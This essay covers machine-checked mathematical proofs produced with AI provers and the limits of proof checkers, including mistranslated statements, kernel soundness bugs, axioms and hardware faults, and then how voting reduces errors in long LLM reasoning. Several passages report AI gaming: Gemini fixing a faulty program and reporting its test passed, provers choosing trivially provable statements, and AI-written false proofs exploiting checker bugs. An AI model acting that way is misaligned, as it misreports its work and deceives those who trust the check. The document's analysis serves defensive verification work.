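Proof checkers belong to a wider class of programs whose correctness rests on a mathematical argument. Some programs in this class are always right within their domain, which a language model working with Lean cannot achieve.

A decision procedure is a method that settles every question of a certain kind. Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and addition, has one. The procedure can settle, for example, whether 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make up every amount from 8 cents upwards (they can). It removes the unknowns from a question one at a time, replacing each with an equivalent condition on the remaining numbers, until only a simple comparison is left. Alfred Tarski found a similar method for the real numbers with addition and multiplication, which logicians study as a "real closed field". In a simple case from school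 algebra, the question "is there an x for which x² + bx + c = 0?" becomes "is b² − 4c at least zero?", which doesn't involve x.

SAT solvers deal with puzzles in which every unknown is either true or false. When a solver finds a solution, anyone can verify it by substituting the values. A report that no solution exists is harder to trust, so modern solvers also write out a certificate, a list of small deductions that ends in a contradiction. A much simpler program then checks each deduction. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method to study whether each whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The certificate for the second result took up about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read, but a program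 could check it line by line.

Chess endgame tablebases are built by working backwards from checkmate. A program first marks every position in which the player to move is checkmated. Any position from which a player can move to one of these is a win. A position is a loss if every available move gives the opponent a win. The program repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Existing tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all, except the few in which castling is still possible. A correctly built tablebase never misplays these endings, though world champions do. It does not cover positions with eight or more pieces.

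### From competition problems to open problems

Lean can express nearly all of mathematics, so a generator paired with it can attempt much more interesting questions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements, with Lean checking each attempt. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, it solved three of the six problems after people translated them into Lean. Some of its proofs took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. In July 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle produced formal solutions to five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal.

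Formalising research-level mathematics was then still slow work for teams of specialists. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, so a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a talk published by Lean (2026), the proof needed only minor corrections, and the team verified and simplified it without fully understanding it.

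By September 2026 AI had taken over much of this labour. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude turned a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. That is about 100,000 lines per page, though the formal version also has to prove results that the original could cite. Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the Xena blog to examine it. His own computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

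Fermat's Last Theorem already had an accepted proof. The results that followed did not.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about them. Statements A and B are that a smooth flow always stays smooth, in unbounded space and in periodically repeating space respectively. Statements C and D are that it can break down in those same settings. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* states all four in Lean as open problems.

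OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the argument in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it in another 17. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spins ever faster as it shrinks, until its speed becomes infinite.

Lean checked that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth starting flow and smooth force have no smooth solution that lasts for all time. (In unbounded space, the theorem concerns solutions whose energy stays bounded.) codekk's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which describes OpenAI's code, explains how to repeat the check with Comparator, a separate tool that tests whether a submitted proof establishes a given statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that outsiders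 therefore don't have to take the company's word for the mathematics. But the check covers only the Lean proof, and Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that that proof does not match OpenAI's written paper.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. They first computed an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a readable proof of breakdown for the unforced Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Tao (2026) records in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both results have Lean formalisations. A day later the numerical calculation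 at the centre of the Navier–Stokes paper was still unpublished, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, so others could not re-run it.

Alpöge released a third result on the same day, a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It existed only as Lean code. Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages, according to Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules of code passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers. No referee could read a proof that long in the usual way, so confidence in it comes almost entirely from the checking.

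#### The invariant subspace problem

The proof that Anthropic published on 2 December is only five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026). It settles the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a transformation that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself, much as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. (A closed subspace contains the limits of its convergent sequences.) Claude built an operator that maps no such subspace into itself, so the answer is no.

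*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, shows what a careful check involves. The auditors first confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s. They then rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, all of which accepted it. The proof contained no "sorry" and used only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

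The auditors also tried to make the check fail. When they deleted the word "closed" from the statement, the theorem became false, and Lean rejected the proof. When they removed one of the three axioms from the Rust kernel's allowed list, that kernel rejected the proof too. These tests show that the software was not simply approving everything.

Human experts had a mixed record on the same problem. In 2023 preprints, Per Enflo and Charles Neville each claimed to prove that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Both claims contradict the theorem that the three kernels accepted.

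### Is a checker a mind?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they concern reasoning. On this view, the kernel only compares symbols with rules, as a calculator does, while the language model produces the ideas and is as fallible as before. The sceptic concludes that engineers have added a good filter to an unreliable mind, and that the generalisation that every mind makes errors still holds.

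This is a reasonable description of the parts, but a kernel alone never proves anything new, and without a kernel somebody else has to check the model's arguments. Together they answered questions that specialists had left open for decades, and the answers required inventions, such as OpenAI's vortex and Claude's operator. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) considers whether mathematics is now about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go, a question that the pocket calculator never prompted.

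It would also be odd to exclude checking from reasoning, since we count it as part of human reasoning. A mathematician who tries ten bad ideas, spots the flaws and publishes the eleventh has reasoned well. In 1947 Turing asked that machines be allowed to make mistakes when trying new techniques, as mathematicians are. The combined system can make such mistakes internally, and it outputs only results that pass the check.

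If error-free reasoning means that no false step occurs anywhere in the thinking, the sceptic is right that these systems are nowhere near it. Only their output is free of errors. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, and a great many of those tokens must have belonged to failed attempts.

### Sound, but not always right

The system is sound, and this can be shown by argument without relying on its track record. Each of the kernel's rules leads only from truths to truths. A proof starts from axioms and definitions and proceeds by these rules, so every step is true, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. The argument assumes that the axioms are consistent, that the kernel implements its rules correctly, and that the formal statement means what its author intended.

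The system often gives no answer, so it is not always right. AlphaProof left three of its six olympiad problems unsolved, and Aristotle left one. OpenAI assigned agents to every open Millennium Prize problem, then moved agents from the others to Navier–Stokes when that looked the most promising. More computing power would let the system answer more questions, but undecidability theorems mean that no sound system can settle every mathematical question.

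This kind of soundness also requires a question that can be stated formally, though such questions are not limited to pure mathematics. According to Lean's website, Microsoft has used Lean to verify cryptographic code in SymCrypt, a library it uses in its products. But axioms do not determine what "PGGB" stands for. A checker could confirm that an answer matches a database entry, but it would do so even if the entry were wrong.

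## What a machine-checked proof does not guarantee

An accepted proof settles the question someone asked only if nothing is wrong with the formal statement, the kernel, the axioms or the computer. Each has gone wrong in practice. Most of these failures have good remedies, but no program can fully verify that a formal statement matches what someone meant.

### Does the formal statement say what its author meant?

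One theorem taught in first courses on analysis says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are a compact set.) *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions in Lean, all of which Lean accepts as properly written statements:

- Version A says that if the set is not empty, it contains a point where the function is at least as high as it is anywhere else in the set. This is the theorem.
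- Version B leaves out "if the set is not empty". It is false, because an empty set has no points.
- Version C says that for every point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, because each point can be paired with itself.

Version B wastes a prover's time but cannot mislead anyone, since a working kernel will reject every proof of it. Version C is more dangerous because the kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof of it, and a user who sees only that the proof passed may think Lean has checked the real theorem. The English sentence doesn't mention empty sets either, so a good translator has to add a condition that mathematicians usually leave unstated.

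Lean's conventions cause other mistakes. Division in Lean always returns a value, so 2 ÷ 0 is 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is also 0. The claim that n − 1 is always less than n is false for Lean's natural numbers, because 0 − 1 is 0.

This kind of error has already produced a misleading success. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved Problem 124 on its own, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that the formal version was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

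#### How often translations go wrong

Published accuracy figures for automatic translation can be far too high. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that the best translation model of the time had a published accuracy of 97%, but a Lean expert judged only 67% of its translations correct.

Later models translate better, but judging their translations is still hard. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests systems on 227 statements from four textbooks. Its two-stage review of rejected translations, with Claude Opus 5.5 running the first stage, misses about one in six of the errors that people confirmed. The human reviewers were also unreliable. Checks in Lean showed that a majority of them had approved at least three translations that did not match the original.

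Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. They scanned about 10,000 problems, counting copies and revised versions, and got 4,833 warnings. Most of these only mark a risk, such as a division where nothing rules out a zero divisor. For 398 of the warnings, the software certified a defect, for instance by finding numbers that make the supposed theorem false. These counts are not error rates, because the same problem can appear in several versions and trigger several warnings.

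Such defects distort test scores in both directions. The researchers gave two AI provers 20 problems with certified defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak inflate scores, because they are easier to prove than the intended problems.

#### What helps

To catch a mistranslation, people need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem's statement fits on one.

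A LessWrong post by experienced proof engineers, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026), warns that even this check can fail when an AI writes the definitions. A common mistake is to define a concept in a way that makes the proof trivial. A model may also replace the problem with an easier one. The engineers gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that the test had passed.

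One sensible precaution, described by a reader in the replies, is to write the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. Any mistakes will then be human and probably random, whereas an AI pushed to produce a proof might choose a statement it can prove. It is even better if a third party writes the statements. For example, Google DeepMind, which was not submitting the proof, wrote Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes problems.

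Software can also test a statement before anyone tries to prove it, by searching for counterexamples or for assumptions that contradict each other. Language models can look for subtler mismatches, though they raise many false alarms. On problems with known defects in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

### Bugs in the checker

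The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. This is serious because any statement follows from a contradiction, so a single soundness bug can let the checker accept a proof of anything.

Lean's developers fixed at least seven soundness bugs in four releases between 22 July and 21 August 2026. Until then, Lean had an excellent record. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel throughout the release history of Lean 3, the previous version. The LessWrong reader who writes theorem statements with little AI help had also written that, as far as they knew, the kernel had no known holes.

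The best known of these concerned the Collatz conjecture. Start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. The conjecture says that repeating this always leads to 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI assistance, that contained no gaps marked "sorry". De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains what had happened:

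1. A definition in Lean can have a parameter that its contents never mention.
2. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped such parameters without checking them.
3. The proof hid a badly formed expression in one of these places and used it to derive a contradiction.

Lean normally catches the bad expression before it reaches the kernel, so the proof had to use special code to send the definition directly to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report with a small example.

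#### Checking with a second kernel

The standard defence is to check the proof with another kernel written by different people. A week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent kernel for Lean, had also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug, but the current version rejected it.

Second kernels are not always independent of the official one. Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Lean's release notes for 21 August describe a further bug that neither the official kernel nor nanoda caught, though the developers believe Lean4Lean would have caught it. Using all three is clearly safer than using any one, but multiplying their failure rates does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that all three fail.

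The same release fixed a bug that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. The kernel recorded which expressions it had found to be equal. If A matched B and B matched C, it concluded that A matched C, even when a direct comparison would have failed. Its answers therefore depended on the order of earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent wrote two false proofs that exploited this, and nanoda rejected both.

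Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq, has had similar problems for longer. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes an estimate of one critical bug a year. One of the fast evaluators Coq used for calculations mishandled definitions with more than 255 cases, which made it possible to prove a falsehood. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before guard checker accepts non terminating fixpoint* describes a more recent bug that required no unusual settings. Rocq accepted a definition that never finished calculating, and from it a user could derive a number equal to its own successor.

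#### Accidents and attacks

Monniaux and Boulmé argued that people are very unlikely to trigger a checker bug by accident and believe a false theorem as a result. Coq's developers likewise list many bugs as low risk in *critical-bugs.md* because only deliberately crafted code would trigger them. This reasoning is less reassuring when the proofs come from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted than when they come from a mathematician who wants to know the truth, because training rewards any proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits a bug.

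In older versions of Lean, a search command outside the kernel could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had verified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this behavior. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, nonsensical proof that Lean's editor displayed as correct because of a fault in a function that cuts up text.

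Anyone checking a proof by an AI should therefore treat it as a possible attack. They should export the finished proof, check it in a separate process with several current kernels, and repeat the check when someone finds a new bug. Repeating the check takes little time. According to Shape of Code, independent researchers took between 212 seconds and 15 minutes to verify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which has about 470,000 lines of Lean.

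In July 2026 Lean's official kernel accepted a false theorem, so a model paired with Lean was not sound in the strict sense. But each of these bugs came from a mistake in the code, not in the logic, and developers could remove it.

### Axioms and Gödel's second theorem

A checker accepts axioms without proof, so if a file declares a statement to be an axiom, any prover can "prove" it by citing the declaration. Of the 398 certified defects in the benchmark audit, 199 were of this type, all in one collection of 325 problems.

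A small mistake in an axiom can undermine every proof that depends on it. Monniaux and Boulmé imagine a programmer who wants to assume that some natural number is less than 10 but types "less than 0". No such number exists, so the axiom contradicts the rest of the system, and every statement becomes provable. They recommend separately proving that some value satisfies the assumption. This is possible for "less than 10", since 0 satisfies it, but the proof fails for "less than 0", which reveals the mistake.

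Axioms that are harmless separately can also contradict each other. Coq's list of critical bugs includes a case where the standard library's axioms for real numbers turned out to be inconsistent with an optional setting of the logic.

Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. Most of mathematics needs only three standard ones, so a fourth is a reason to look closely. In a December 2025 post on Lean's discussion forum, Jason Rute advised people who had used AI to write proofs that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Commands that list axioms can also have bugs. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* describes a case where Rocq's command reports no assumptions even though someone had switched off a safety check, but Rocq's separate checker rejects the file.

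A machine-checked proof does not guarantee that the standard axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so Lean's logic cannot do so if it is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including the false claim that it is consistent, so a system's proof of its own consistency would provide no reassurance.

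The theorem does allow a proof of consistency in a stronger system. Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if the usual axioms of set theory, with some additions, are consistent. Accepting this proof still requires trusting set theory, but mathematicians have worked with set theory for a century, and most already rely on it.

Gödel's theorem also gives no reason to think that any particular checked proof is wrong. It doesn't rule out proving that a kernel's code follows its rules, which is a claim about a program and can be true whether or not the rules are consistent. Lean4Lean is an attempt at such a proof. A complete one would have ruled out the bugs of summer 2026 that came from mistakes in the kernel's code, although it would still depend on the software and hardware beneath the kernel.

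### Hardware, and an old dispute about programs

Hardware faults, which Turing called "errors of functioning", can affect a proof checker too. A stray electrical disturbance can flip a bit in memory, and a program can flip bits on purpose by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells, an attack called RowHammer. Repeating the check on another machine guards against random faults, because the same fault is very unlikely to occur twice at the same point. But a design flaw would recur on every chip of the same type, so the second machine should have a different kind of processor.

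Programs that have to keep running on real hardware are more vulnerable than proofs, which people can recheck later. Coopersmith (2026) points out on a security mailing list that formal proofs did not protect against Spectre and Meltdown. These attacks were made public in 2018 and let one program read another's secrets, because processors worked differently from the models used in the proofs.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis claimed that proofs about programs would never play the role in computing that proofs play in mathematics. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and use it in new work, and that nobody would do this for a long, dull proof about a program. They also argued that real programs keep changing and that their specifications are very complicated.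 An earlier version of the paper opened with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser to someone proposing a formal definition of correctness meant to match the intuitive one: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and we have to observe it to find out whether it behaves as the proof assumes. Fetzer concluded that verification can never guarantee what a physical machine will do.

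#### What testing found in CompCert

CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions for a processor. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the instructions do what the original code specifies, provided the code's behaviour is well defined. Its history is a good test of both objections.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any difference meant at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, produced wrong code for some valid program without warning.

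CompCert's six errors of this kind were all in a part that the proof did not cover. In one case, a program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled code gave false because CompCert had not treated −1 as negative in the comparison. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues tested the new development version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code, a result they had for no other compiler.

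A second group of failures came from an incomplete specification. CompCert's model of one processor omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits, so the compiler sometimes produced numbers that were too large. The assembler, which converts the compiler's output into machine code, caught the mistake.

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's known bugs about a decade later and again found none in the verified parts. Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which prints the instructions as text. One modified version of CompCert printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which means the opposite. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend more ordinary testing, which would have caught many of these errors.

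#### seL4 and a program verified in Lean

seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its developers proved that its code does what its specification says. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists whole classes of common bugs that the proof rules out, such as operations whose effect the C language leaves undefined. The proof has conditions, however. seL4's documentation says that it keeps programs isolated from each other only if whoever sets up the system does not give them permission to change each other's data.

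*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* described a similar pattern in April 2026. Its author found two bugs in a program verified in Lean. According to a comment on a forum copy of the article, one let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had specified that the program should prevent this. The other was in the supporting software that runs Lean programs, and the proof relied on that software being correct.

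De Millo and colleagues were too pessimistic about what verification could achieve. CompCert's proof achieved what decades of testing had not achieved for other compilers, and it did so without relying on a community of readers. De Millo and colleagues were right that specifications are hard to write, and many of the surviving errors are in specifications or in code that nobody specified. Fetzer's point also stands, but it applies equally to bridges and aircraft, and engineers still calculate loads for those.

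### How much everyday reasoning can a checker cover?

Most questions that people ask a chatbot are not about theorems. One commercial attempt to extend formal checking to ordinary text is Automated Reasoning checks, a feature that Amazon made generally available to business customers in August 2025. It works in three steps:

1. The customer supplies a document of rules, such as a policy on parental leave. A language model turns it into variables and logical rules, which the customer can inspect and edit.
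2. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same variables.
3. A solver determines whether the rules imply the answer, contradict it or leave it open.

Suppose the policy allows staff to take parental leave after 12 months of full-time work. A chatbot tells someone who started seven months ago that she can take leave now. The translation sets the length of service to seven months, and the solver reports that the answer contradicts the policy.

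The third step is as reliable as other logical solvers, but the first two steps have the same weakness as translation into Lean. If the model drops the word "full-time" from the rule, the solver will approve a wrong answer for a part-time worker even though its logic is faultless. Amazon's system reduces this risk by translating the text several times and reporting an ambiguity when the versions disagree, which is a form of abstention. It cannot detect the error this way if every version leaves out the same words.

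Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". This is the company's own figure, and "up to" makes it a best case, not an average. Taken at face value, it still means at least one wrong verdict in every 100, so it is a claim of bounded error. The proof covers only the translated version of an answer, so the feature does not mathematically prove that the answer itself is right.

The outside evidence concerns translation in general, not Amazon's product. The drop from 97% to 67% when an expert did the judging shows how much a published accuracy figure can depend on the judge. Workplace policies should be easier to translate than university mathematics because their logic is simpler. But policies are full of words that lack the exact definitions mathematical terms have. A buyer would learn more from testing the feature on their own company's documents, with staff who know the rules judging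 the verdicts, than from the advertised figure.

Formal checking suits everyday questions that clear rules settle, such as whether a tax allowance applies or whether two appointments clash. It is little use for predicting whether a patient will recover or a business will succeed. Many questions fall in between. If a contract requires "reasonable notice", a solver can apply the rule only after someone has decided how many days are reasonable.

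## Whether repetition and voting can remove errors from long reasoning

Most questions have no proof checker, so developers often run a model several times on the same question and keep the most common answer. Repetition matters most for long tasks, where one wrong step can spoil everything that follows.

### How small errors add up

If a task has n steps and each step fails independently with probability e, the chance that every step succeeds is (1 − e)ⁿ. A system that gets 99% of steps right will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 37% of the time.

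In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that autoregressive language models, which produce each token from the tokens before it, are "doomed". The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces his posts, which define e as the probability that a token takes the answer out of the tree of correct answers. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, so a solution would require models that are not autoregressive. He later repeated the argument at New York University, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

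The formula assumes that e stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) notes that in a 2024 interview LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet the assumptions. A model that writes a wrong number and then corrects it can still reach the right answer. So e should count only the mistakes that the model never corrects, and these may be much rarer than mistakes overall.

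Errors may also be concentrated in a few places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a small number of "key tokens" determine whether a text is coherent, and that the rest are nearly always correct. If only 20 tokens in a text of 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error, the whole text is right 82% of the time. Accuracy falls slowly with length only if key tokens become a smaller share of the text as it grows. That is plausible for an essay but less so for a long sum, where every digit matters.

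*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task a system can complete. If p is the accuracy per step and s is the required chance of success, the longest task has about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement that looks tiny on an ordinary test can therefore let a system complete tasks ten times as long. But as long as the error rate per step, e, is above zero, the chance of success still falls toward zero as tasks get longer.

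### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a way to reduce errors from unreliable parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a series of lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956. His basic idea was to give the same input to three identical machines and accept the majority's output. If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. An error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%.

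Taking more votes reduces the chance of error much further. The table's figures hold if the votes are independent, each vote is right 99% of the time, and only one wrong answer is possible.

| Votes per step | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% |

The part that counts the votes can also fail, with some probability ε. If each of three votes has error rate η, the error rate after the vote is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When ε is small, repeated voting keeps the error rate only slightly above ε. When ε is 1/6 or more, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann's first complete design required ε to be below 0.73%, and each extra step in the longest chain roughly tripled the number of parts. A chain of 160 steps would have needed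 about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

His second design replaced each wire with a bundle of thousands. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. Extra parts repeatedly shuffle the wires and take votes among small groups of them, which pushes a slightly corrupted bundle back towards the right answer. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds and failing once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors, the computer would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. With 25% more wires in each bundle, it would be about 1,600 times as reliable.

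Von Neumann's machines never reach an error rate of zero, but their designers can choose how close it gets to zero. His analysis assumes a constant failure probability, unaffected by time or earlier inputs, which he called "unrealistic". He also warned that when signals return to the part that produced them, the machine may be one that "remembers its mistakes". Both problems have appeared in language models.

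### A million steps without an error

The best demonstration of voting with language models uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

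In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, their system makes separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call receives only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, and the system passes both to the next step.

For each move, the system samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves if accuracy per answer is 99.9%. If accuracy is 99%, the chance falls to 34%, but setting k to 4 would raise it to 99%.

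The researchers also discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format before counting the votes, since both problems tended to accompany errors in the model's reasoning. In one long sample, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2. It found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one, and kept repeating itself until it reached the token limit. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. When the researchers repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on the same step more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

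The system made every move correctly. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million in total, and most of the cost came from the first three rounds of answers. In theory, the cost of this method grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the required voting margin grows with the logarithm of that number. Asking for several moves per call would be far more expensive, since the chance of getting a whole sequence right shrinks with every move added. The researchers estimated that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with other commercial models.

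One move needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some samples treated disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, as the top disk. They then moved disk 13 onto that peg, although disk 2 was on top. These samples recorded the resulting position in two ways, so the system counted them as separate answers, which split the votes for the wrong move. The right answer eventually won, and further samples extended its lead.

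#### Why the puzzle suited the method

The researchers already knew the method for every step and put it in the prompt. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the model was to move disk 1 to the next peg clockwise; otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left disk 1 alone. The model only had to follow this rule a million times, not work out how to solve the puzzle.

Other features of the task helped too. Nearly all the steps were about equally easy, and a short list of disks contained all the information the model needed. Every move had one right answer in an exact format, which made votes easy to count. Because the researchers could compute the correct moves, they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose k before the full run. Few real tasks have all these features. For example, a doctor making a diagnosis has no rule that gives the next step, and two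 doctors can word the same conclusion differently.

A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle without error. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out very long tasks. In a smaller experiment, their system also had to decide how to break a multiplication into parts. With enough votes, it solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

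### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried single steps and voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones swap places. With 12 checkers a side, it takes 168 moves, far fewer than the 20-disk puzzle. The prompt again gave the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 checkers a side, but only 16% of the time with 12.

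Most moves had an error rate near zero, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Typically it had to copy a long row of identical checkers and left one out. Voting makes these errors more likely. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time.

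Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model predict eight moves at a time from several nearby positions, then combine the predictions for the disputed move. GPT-5.2 got one hard move right 50% of the time when it started from that move, and 100% of the time when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers a side 76% of the time, using more than four times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

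### Votes from one model

On questions with many possible answers, voting can succeed even when the model is usually wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over dozens of other answers, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the right one. The vote will almost always fail if the right answer has a 30% share and one particular mistake has 40%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

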